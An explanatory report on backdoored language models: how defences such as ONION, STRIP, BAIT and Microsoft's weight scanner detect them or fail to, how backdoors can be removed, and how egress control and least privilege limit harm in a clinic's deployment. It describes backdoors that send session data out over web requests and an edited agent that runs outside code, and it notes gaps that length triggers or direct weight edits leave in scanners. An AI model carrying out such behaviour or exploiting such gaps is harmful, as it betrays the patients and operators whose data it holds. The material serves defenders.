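Deployers usually test a model before putting it into service, but a backdoored model passes almost any ordinary test. The methods that find backdoors each rely on an assumption about the trigger or the planted behaviour, and the most effective ones need the model's weights.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A normal evaluation measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions. If the trigger appears in one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 questions has only a 9.5% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). On questions without the trigger, the backdoored model does about as well as a clean one.

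Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² five-token phrases. Testing a million phrases a second would take about a billion years. The search would also miss any trigger that isn't a phrase, such as the length of a conversation.

Defenders therefore have to narrow the search, and how they can do so depends on their access.

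| What the defender can reach | Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Text going into the model | Filtering inputs | The trigger looks out of place |
| The model's outputs, sometimes with their probabilities | Probing outputs | The planted output is unusually consistent |
| The weights | Searching for triggers | The trigger is a fixed phrase that has left traces in the model |
| The weights and a trusted original | Comparing weights | The original is clean, and tampering looks different from normal fine-tuning |

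### Filters and output tests against a length trigger

These assumptions do not hold for MetaBackdoor, the attack triggered by input length. Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences on models that gave the attacker's label to any news text of at least 90 tokens.

ONION is a filter that deletes words that make a text less predictable, as a trigger such as "cf" usually does. The news texts contained no such odd words. At its most aggressive setting, ONION still shortened them from 100 tokens to 89.9 on average, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 90.5%. The rate fell only because the deletions happened to push some texts below the attacker's threshold. They would also damage a deployer's inputs.

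STRIP checks whether an output is suspiciously stable. It makes several copies of an input, mixes unrelated text into each, and measures the entropy of the model's first output token,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same output. A clean model's answer should vary as the added text changes, whereas a trigger should keep forcing the same answer.

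| Length of the original input | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35 to 44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45 to 54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55 to 64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65 to 70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The text that STRIP added was about 60 tokens long, so it pushed the longer inputs past the 90-token threshold and triggered the backdoor. A defender who tested only inputs of about 30 tokens would have concluded that the model was clean. If only a narrow range of lengths triggered the backdoor, the added text could push inputs past that range and hide the backdoor.

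BAIT, the third defence, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed sentence tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of it once given the beginning, so BAIT searches for continuations with this pattern. On the length-triggered models, it found either nothing or an unrelated string. The planted output was a short news label, so there may have been almost no continuation for BAIT to detect.

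Wen and colleagues say that a defender who knows about length triggers can look for them by asking similar questions at different lengths and checking for a sudden change in behaviour. This takes few tests if the trigger is a length threshold. Their email-sending backdoor activated in about 78% of conversations longer than 700 tokens, so three independent test conversations above that length would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.22³). A trigger set to one exact length is much harder to find, because the tester may have to try every length the assistant accepts. The tester also has to inspect the tool calls, since the visible reply may look normal.

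### Microsoft's scanner

A deployer who has a model's weights can search the model for traces of a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduces a scanner for open-weight models that relies on three signals.

- **Altered processing.** When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which produces a distinctive pattern of attention. The output also becomes more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that forces one fixed sentence leaves only one.
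- **Leaked training examples.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, and can be made to repeat them.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how the scanner works.

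1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of this text repeats training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It extracts the fragments that recur most often, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment *x* before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score,

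   *L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

   where *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the fragment, *H* is the entropy of the output, *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer still is, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are constants. A real trigger should make all three terms low.
4. It tries the ten fragments with the lowest scores on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

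The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models (270 million to 14 billion parameters), 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence (87.8%) and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. In the five hostile-sentence models it missed, the real trigger either was not among the extracted fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

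The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Even a low rate matters on a public hub, where nearly all models are presumably clean. If ten models out of 100,000 had backdoors, a scanner with these detection rates would find about nine, but a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 1,000 clean models.

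Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner did better than the detectors BAIT and ICLScan on the same families of models. For example, it detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, compared with 92.3% for BAIT and 33.3% for ICLScan. But BAIT's printed rates are impossible for the stated numbers of models (one is 42.8% of six models, which would be 2.57 models), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

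### What the scanner may miss

The scanner's last step must recognise a change in behaviour. For the hostile sentence, it checked whether the answers had become similar, and for insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that quietly reads session memory and sends out the result would probably need a third check, which the researchers did not test. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defence among several.

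The experiments also used fixed trigger phrases that the models had learned from poisoned fine-tuning data. A trigger based on length has no phrase to recover. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the Lazarus technique, may not use any poisoned training examples, so the model would have none to leak.

Topic triggers may also be hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the leakage idea but not Microsoft's whole procedure, which uses its own prompts and many more settings.

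Fuzzy triggers have better independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors. But the effect varies between models. In the Microsoft study, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial or approximate triggers.

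Other researchers have tried to find the trigger for a known bad behaviour. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching a model's internal activations for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

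Finding the part of a model that detects a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

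There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. According to a research article by Origin, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that are cryptographically undetectable, even by someone who can read all the weights. The result is not specific to language models, and it is unclear how far it applies to them, but it is a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

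### Comparing weights with a trusted original

A defender who has a clean original can compare the suspect model with it instead of guessing the trigger. In November 2026, after publishing the Lazarus technique, Microsoft recommended comparing every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its claimed base model. Help Net Security reports that deployers should do this before deployment and after each update.

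The comparison has to separate tampering from legitimate fine-tuning, which also changes the weights. If **w** is a neuron's weight vector in the original and **w**′ is the same vector in the suspect model, the relative change is

|**w**′ − **w**| / |**w**|.

Microsoft's detection method relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%, and an attacker has replaced seven of them completely. Those seven might have changed by 100% or more, so they would be at the top of a list sorted by size of change.

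A backdoor planted through poisoned fine-tuning would be much harder to identify by comparing weights, because training on poisoned examples can also spread small changes across the model. If someone publishes a fine-tuned medical model, the comparison will only confirm that the weights have changed, which the deployer already knows. Neither this comparison nor a checksum can reveal a backdoor that the original provider planted.

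Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to inspect the weights, and says they can spot unusual edits. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objects in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using such agents in practice. He adds that catching the researchers' own edits does not show that the method would catch a backdoor designed to avoid it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, partly agrees. He told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

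An attacker might spread one large change across hundreds of neurons. The published advice includes no error rates for that case, so deployers cannot tell how much to trust a comparison that shows no sign of a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

A deployer who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest method, but its results vary widely. In the experiments described earlier, it almost eliminated a voice trigger from Whisper, left a length trigger working about 40% of the time, and strengthened the attack that extracts fine-tuning data.

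*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, by researchers at Tohoku University and the Japanese telecoms company NTT, proposes a more targeted method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the two backdoors use similar internal mechanisms, removing the defender's should also disable the attacker's.

To test this assumption, the researchers measured how each trigger changes the model's activations. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for a prompt *x* at some layer, the effect of trigger *t* is the average of

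*h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*)

over many prompts. They compared the effects of two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both push the activations in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a nonsense word and a writing style.

The main experiments used backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with quality scored out of 10 on MT-Bench. "Clean fine-tuning" here means training on examples of refusals.

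| Unknown trigger | Success before | After clean fine-tuning | After dummy method | Quality before | Quality after dummy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% | 5.04 | 5.19 |

Quality scores did not fall on Llama but dropped by 10% to 13% on Mistral-7B. Another method, BEEAR, reduced the random-string backdoor's success rate on Llama to 8.08% but severely degraded the model, lowering its quality score to 1.59. Removing half of the adapter's smallest weights left the same backdoor working 74.75% of the time, and storing the weights at lower precision left it working 82.83% of the time.

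These are large improvements, but each rate comes from one run with 99 test prompts, so 1.01% is a single success. A program judged the answers by searching for words that indicate a refusal, which can misclassify some of them.

The main obstacle for a deployer is that the dummy backdoor must have the same purpose as the unknown one. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected a backdoor for harmful requests. A clinic worried about data theft would therefore have to plant and remove a dummy data-theft backdoor, which the researchers did not try. It could use several dummies to cover several purposes, but this would cost more and might damage the model's ordinary abilities. The researchers also did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

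### Diluting a backdoor with a clean model

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) weaken a backdoor without fine-tuning the compromised model. They train a clean model on a small dataset, less than 10% of the training samples, and merge its weights with those of the compromised model. They also add short, harmless explanations of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

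The restaurant-review model from the first section shows why merging can work. Its backdoor was the weight *c* = 2 for "heron". A clean version might have *c* = 0 and otherwise the same weights. Averaging the two gives *c* = 1 and leaves the weights for "good" and "bad" unchanged. "Bad parking heron" then scores −1 + 1 = 0, which is no longer above zero, so the model correctly outputs "negative".

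Large networks are less orderly, and too much merging could also weaken useful abilities. Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models, including Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, against eight attacks. They report that it cut the success rate of advanced attacks by 98% in the best case, maintained accuracy on clean data, and resisted attackers who adapted to it.

Lethe was designed for a company that gives its own model and data to an outside firm for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the model it gets back. Such a company still has the original model and some clean data, but a deployer who downloads a model that was backdoored from the start may have no clean, related model to merge with it.

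Testing and removal can also happen too early. BadBone (2026), a backdoor demonstrated on image models, stays dormant until someone customises the model. A deployer who tests such a model on arrival, finds nothing and then fine-tunes it may activate the backdoor after the last safety check. It is an open question whether the same design would work in a language-model assistant, but repeating the tests after every round of fine-tuning is a sensible precaution.

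### What customers of hosted models can check

A company that uses a model through someone else's service can't scan the model's weights, compare them with an original or retrain them to remove a backdoor. Some services do let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but customers still can't inspect the resulting weights.

| Check or remedy | Customer of a hosted model | Deployer who holds the weights |
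|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming text | Yes | Yes |
| Vary length, date, topic and style, and inspect tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how variable the outputs are | Yes, by repeating requests | Yes, directly from the probabilities |
| Run Microsoft's scanner | No | Yes |
| Compare weights with the original | No | Only if a trusted original is available |
| Remove the backdoor | Switch to another model or rely on the host | Retrain, merge or replace the model |

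Customers can still test the complete assistant. A clinic could create invented patients, give the assistant simulated email and search tools, and hold conversations of different lengths about the drugs its patients take. Any unexplained attempt to send a record would be a warning, whether or not a backdoor caused it. The clinic can choose topics that its own patients are likely to raise, which a general scanner can't do. The test would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by a string known only to the attacker.

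The customer depends on the host for everything else. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, Microsoft's measures for its model platform Foundry include checking where models come from, scanning their containers and admitting only trusted publishers. The company is also working on automatic weight analysis and on cryptographic signatures that would show whether anyone has altered a model. A customer can ask a host which of these checks it applies to a particular model and whether it repeats them after updates, but usually cannot verify the answer.

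A deployer who holds the weights has more options, but needs the staff and computing power to use them. A small clinic that downloads a model and never scans it is no better protected than a customer using a hosted model, and may be worse off if the host would have done the checks. The clinic still has one lasting advantage because its downloaded file stays the same until someone changes it. A host can replace its model overnight, and the customer's earlier tests then apply to a model no longer in use.

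## How deployment context changes the severity of a backdoor

No test can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so a deployer also has to consider how much damage an undetected backdoor would do. The damage depends mostly on the deployer's choices, such as which records the assistant can read and where it can send data.

### Four factors in the expected harm

The expected harm from one task, such as answering a question or summarising a letter, is the product of four factors:

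expected harm = *P*(compromise) × *P*(trigger) × *P*(exit) × *H*.

- *P*(compromise) is the chance that the model contains a backdoor.
- *P*(trigger) is the chance that, if it does, the task activates the backdoor, whether through the trigger or by accident.
- *P*(exit) is the chance that private data then reaches the attacker.
- *H* is the harm if it does.

No one has measured *P*(compromise). Doing so would require counting the backdoored models in service, and the available detection methods miss too many kinds of backdoor for that. The formula is therefore an aid to reasoning, and a clinic can't use it to estimate how many patients will lose data.

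It can still help the clinic compare two designs, such as a model with web access and the same model without it. *P*(compromise) is the same for both because the model is the same. If web access makes the product of the other three factors 100 times larger, the expected harm is also 100 times larger, whether one model in ten has a backdoor or one in a million.

Deciding whether a control is worth its price is harder, because the clinic pays for it whether or not the model has a backdoor, but benefits only if it does. The clinic can still calculate how likely a backdoor must be for the control to pay for itself. If a control costs €10,000 a year and would prevent €2 million of expected harm a year in a compromised model, *P*(compromise) must be above 10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5%. The threshold is lower for a control that also stops prompt injection.

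### One model in four deployments

Suppose a clinic adopts a model with a backdoor triggered by the name of one drug. When triggered, the model collects any private data it can reach and sends it to the attacker by any available route. This example assumes an unusually flexible backdoor, since an attacker would normally have to train one for particular tools. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and one unit of harm is the harm from disclosing one patient's letter.

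| Deployment | *P*(trigger) | *P*(exit) | *H* | Expected harm per task if the model is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline document summariser | 2% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Hosted chat service without tools | 2% | 1% | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Self-hosted assistant with memory and web access | 2% | 90% | 20 | 0.36 |
| Unattended agent with files and a terminal | 10% | 90% | 1,000 | 90 |

The summariser reads one letter at a time on a computer with no network connection. Some letters mention the drug, but the data can leak only if the model hides them in a summary, as in TrojanStego, and somebody publishes or forwards that summary almost unchanged.

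In the chat service, an outside company runs the model and patients type their questions. Only *P*(exit) has changed, to 1%. When an ordinary patient mentions the drug, the answer goes back to that patient and the attacker gets nothing. The 1% is the share of triggered conversations in which the user is working with the attacker to obtain confidential text from the model's context.

Adding web access raises *P*(exit) because the model can send data straight to the attacker's server. Adding memory raises *H* because that data now includes months of conversations and contact details. Together, the two changes multiply the expected harm by 90 × 20 = 1,800. Zhang and Pei mention servers that bundle memory with web search, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

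The unattended agent maintains the clinic's computers overnight. It reads many files during each job, so *P*(trigger) is higher, and *H* is far higher because the files include every patient's records and the passwords to other systems. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who edited ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and had an agent running the edited model repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside program. Such errors are routine in repair work, so an attacker could wait for one without interacting with the agent.

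The clinic has only one set of files, so a second theft adds little harm to the first, and the agent's score of 90 per task can't be multiplied by 100 jobs to get 9,000 units of harm. The timing of the first theft matters most. With a 9% chance per job, the chance of at least one theft in 50 jobs is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 99%.

The chat service scores only ten times as high as the summariser, so a modest error in either system's *P*(exit) could reverse their order. But the scores of the chat service and the assistant with web access differ by a factor of 1,800, so a tenfold error in both *P*(exit) and *H* would not change their order.

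The order also depends on how the deployer has used its data. If the clinic had fine-tuned the chat model on its patients' messages, a backdoor that extracts fine-tuning data might expose 2,000 of them through ordinary answers. With *H* = 2,000, the chat service would score 0.4, slightly more than the assistant with memory and web access.

### What a privacy study measured about system choices

*On the Privacy of LLMs*, a May 2026 study by researchers in Qatar, measured how some of these choices affect leakage. In this ablation study, the researchers changed one part of a system at a time and repeated the same attack. Most attacks were on models without a backdoor, so those results show how much a system leaks before anyone tampers with it.

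Two of the attacks use membership inference to test whether a particular document is in the collection that an assistant retrieves from. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a document from the collection above one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

In one attack, the attacker gives the assistant part of a document and checks how closely its answer resembles the rest. The attack's score ranged from 0.577 to 0.895 across four collections of documents, but only from 0.519 to 0.677 across five language models and from 0.570 to 0.624 across four styles of prompt. The documents therefore seem to matter more than the model. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same baseline set-up scored from 0.620 to 0.690 in different experiments.

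In the other attack, the attacker blanks out ten hard-to-guess words in a document and asks the assistant to fill them in. On a collection of medical conversations, this attack scored 0.998 against Llama 3 and 0.714 against Mistral. A deployer who had tried only the weaker attack could easily have concluded that the system was fairly safe. Both attacks require the attacker to have the document already.

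The researchers also tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from seven older models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model a blank email header 5,000 times and checked the answers against the real data. Within one family of models, the average number of real addresses rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. Repetition in the training data mattered even more. Across all the experiments, the models revealed 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once (3 of 1,806) and 26.9% of those that occurred at least 50 times (1,191 of 4,422).

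A clinic that plans to fine-tune a model could start by removing the details that recur most often, such as those in email signatures. It should also check apparent leaks against the real data. In one test, a model produced an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which only 27 were real.

In another experiment relevant to *H*, researchers asked ten models to infer personal details from 525 synthetic conversations. On average, the models got the person's gender right 86.8% of the time and their age, to within about five years, 38.9% of the time. Someone who steals an ordinary conversation may therefore learn more than the user explicitly disclosed.

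In the backdoor experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests that contained a rare trigger word and 400 that did not. The models learned to comply with requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that did not. The attack success rate ranged from 85.7% (TinyLlama) to 95.2% (GPT-2).

Clean accuracy, the share of harmful requests without the trigger that a model refused, ranged from 78.9% to 98.7%. GPT-2 and Mistral-7B had the lowest rate and failed to refuse about one in five. A deployer who tested refusals would probably notice this. The study gives no refusal rates for the models before poisoning, so the backdoor may not have caused all of these failures.

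The study recommends treating backdoors as a critical threat, especially in fine-tuning and in systems that retrieve documents. Its results support the concern about fine-tuning, but the backdoor experiment involved no retrieval, private data or tools. It also tested none of the controls a deployer could use to lower *P*(exit) or *H*.

### Controls that lower each factor

A deployer can apply the controls in the next table without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. Zhang and Pei propose controlling outgoing traffic, separating tools, auditing tool calls, and checking where models come from, but they tested none of these controls. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends least privilege, isolated environments for running code, limits on outgoing traffic, and human approval. Microsoft's published advice gives no test results for these measures.

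| Control | What it blocks | What can still leak | Cost in usefulness | Tested against a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | Requests to servers that are not on an approved list | Answers to colluding users, published text, and data sent to approved sites that the attacker can read | The assistant can't search the whole web | Not by Zhang and Pei; blocking ordinary web connections failed against Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoor |
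| Separating tools | Reading stored data and sending it out in the same session | Anything the user types in a session with web access | Web searches can't draw on the user's history | Not by Zhang and Pei |
| Auditing tool calls | Requests in which the audit recognises private data | Data that the audit misses | Delays and false alarms | Not by Zhang and Pei |
| Least privilege | Access to data the job doesn't require | Data the job does require | Somebody must set permissions for each job, and unexpected jobs may fail | No results in Microsoft's advice |
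| Human approval | Tool calls that a reviewer rejects | Calls that look harmless or that nobody reviews | Staff time, and the agent can't work unattended | No results in Microsoft's advice |

Egress control lowers *P*(exit). If the clinic's assistant can contact only a drug database and the clinic's own calendar, *P*(exit) might fall from 90% to 5%, which would lower the score from 0.36 to 0.02.

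Zhang and Pei recommend approved lists in the main text of their paper, but in an appendix they call them impractical for general-purpose retrieval, which has to reach many different sources. A clinic can still list the few sites its assistant needs, whereas a personal assistant that helps with holidays, recipes and tax returns cannot work from a short list. Zhang and Pei also suggest limiting how much data each tool may send. That would make it harder to steal a whole database, but a patient's name and diagnosis fit in an ordinary search query.

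Separating tools mainly lowers *H*. One part of the assistant can read session memory but can't send data out, while another can search the web but can't read the memory. A backdoor in the part with web access can then steal only the current conversation. If this reduces *H* from 20 to 1, the score falls from 0.36 to 0.018. But the assistant can no longer look up which nearby pharmacy stocks a patient's usual medicine unless the patient enters the details again or approves an exception.

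Combining egress control and separation would give a score of 0.02 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.001, which is 1/360 of the score with neither. This assumes that the two measures fail independently. If the same server enforces both, one configuration mistake could disable them together.

An audit of tool calls can look for long unreadable strings, or for text that matches what session memory has just returned. Legitimate software also sends unreadable strings, so Zhang and Pei expect many false alarms. If the assistant makes 10,000 requests a day and the audit wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 100 false alarms a day to investigate. Matching against session memory is more specific but may miss data that the model has reworded.

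The audit also has to cover the whole request, but Zhang and Pei point out that many interfaces show users a shortened web address and that even detailed logs often omit the full contents. An audit lowers *P*(exit) only if it can stop a request before the software sends it, though a later audit may still help the clinic find out whom to notify.

Least privilege lowers *H* by giving the assistant only the access its job requires. The overnight agent might need to restart servers but have no reason to open patients' records. Many current permission systems are too coarse for this. A user who approves "web search" usually approves every address the assistant might contact, without seeing any of them.

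Human approval lowers *P*(exit) if the reviewer can recognise a bad request. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each takes 20 seconds to check. Reviewing them all would take about 67 minutes, and the reviewer's attention would probably fade well before the end. Microsoft advises requiring approval only for high-impact calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions. That would cover the command in Papailiopoulos's demonstration. But Back-Reveal uses only a memory lookup and a web request, both of which a deployer might class as routine.

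The filters that failed against Back-Reveal inspect only the reply to a web request. They can't prevent the first theft, because the request has already delivered the data by the time the reply arrives.

### Self-hosted and hosted models

A clinic that runs a model on its own servers keeps its patients' conversations away from a provider's staff and from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. But the clinic has to choose and verify the model itself, and a backdoored model with web access can still send those conversations out.

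A rough inequality shows the trade-off. Let *c*ₛ and *c*ₕ be the chances that the self-hosted and hosted models are compromised. Let *L* be the expected yearly loss from a compromised model, assuming both have the same tools and data. Let *D* be the expected yearly loss from break-ins or misuse at the provider, and *B* the expected yearly loss from ordinary break-ins at the clinic. Self-hosting is safer when

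(*c*ₛ − *c*ₕ) × *L* < *D* − *B*.

Suppose keeping the data in-house saves €5,000 a year (*D* − *B*) and *L* is €2 million. Self-hosting is safer only if it raises the chance of compromise by less than 5,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.25 percentage points. If egress control reduces *L* to €100,000, the clinic can tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points. For a small clinic, *B* may be larger than *D*, because a large provider can usually afford better security staff. In that case, self-hosting makes sense only if the clinic is less likely than the provider to choose a compromised model.

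No one has measured *c*ₛ or *c*ₕ. A large host probably checks its models more carefully than a clinic could, but its customers usually can't verify this themselves.

Criminals have targeted people who download models to protect private data. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a copycat page soon offered an apparent copy of the model. Users who followed the page's instructions ran a script that infected Windows computers with software that stole browser data, screenshots and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the figure. The security company HiddenLayer traced the theft to the script rather than to a backdoor in the weights.

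A hosted service that strictly limits outside connections is less exposed to Back-Reveal, but a clinic that hosts its own model can impose the same limits. The clinic can also disconnect the model from the internet, which a customer of a hosted service can't do. An offline model with few tools is therefore probably the safest choice for the clinic's most sensitive records, even if its origin is less certain than a hosted model's. The argument for self-hosting is much weaker when the clinic wants an assistant that can search the open web.

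### How realistic is the threat?

The main reasons to take backdoors seriously are their success rates in the laboratory and their low cost. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

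The model in one experiment wrote insecure code but did not steal data itself. Back-Reveal, which does steal data, used far more poisoned examples, but an attacker who publishes a finished model can generate them easily. In either case, cost is unlikely to stop a criminal. It is harder to get the model into a deployment that has useful data and a way to send it out, and neither experiment measured how often an attacker would succeed.

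*P*(compromise) also depends on whether criminals would choose to backdoor a model's weights. The fake Privacy Filter page shows that they know how to use model hubs, but also that they have a simpler option. A malicious script can steal data as soon as someone runs it, while a backdoor in the weights works only if a deployer connects the right tools and the trigger occurs. Prompt injection is often easier too. Criminals may find backdoors more useful as companies give agents more access, or as hubs get better at catching malicious scripts.

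Public reports up to early December 2026 contain no confirmed case of criminals using a backdoor in a language model's weights. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that is weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor.

How much we can infer from the lack of confirmed attacks depends on how likely someone would be to recognise one. If investigators identify and publicly report 5% of incidents, the chance of no reports would be 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% after ten incidents and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% after 100. On that assumption, the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against widespread use of backdoors but weak evidence against a few successful attacks. The 5% is a guess, and the true share could be much lower because a backdoor leaves no malicious instruction in the logs.

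Laboratory results may also depend on details of the experiment. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports further experiments with deliberately backdoored models like those in the "Sleeper Agents" study. The researchers found the models more confusing than they had expected, and they recommend checking carefully whether such results hold when the set-up changes. This caution applies both to claims that a backdoor will survive further training and to claims that a particular defence will remove it.

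Kevin Kirkwood and Gabrielle Hempel of Exabeam gave ITPro different views of Microsoft's research. Kirkwood was sceptical, and said that the term "sleeper agent" makes a supply-chain attack sound more dramatic. Hempel was more worried, mainly because companies increasingly let models run commands and reach sensitive information. Their views are compatible, because Kirkwood's doubts are mostly about how likely an attack is, while Hempel's concern is about *H*, which a deployer can reduce today by removing access that an agent doesn't need.
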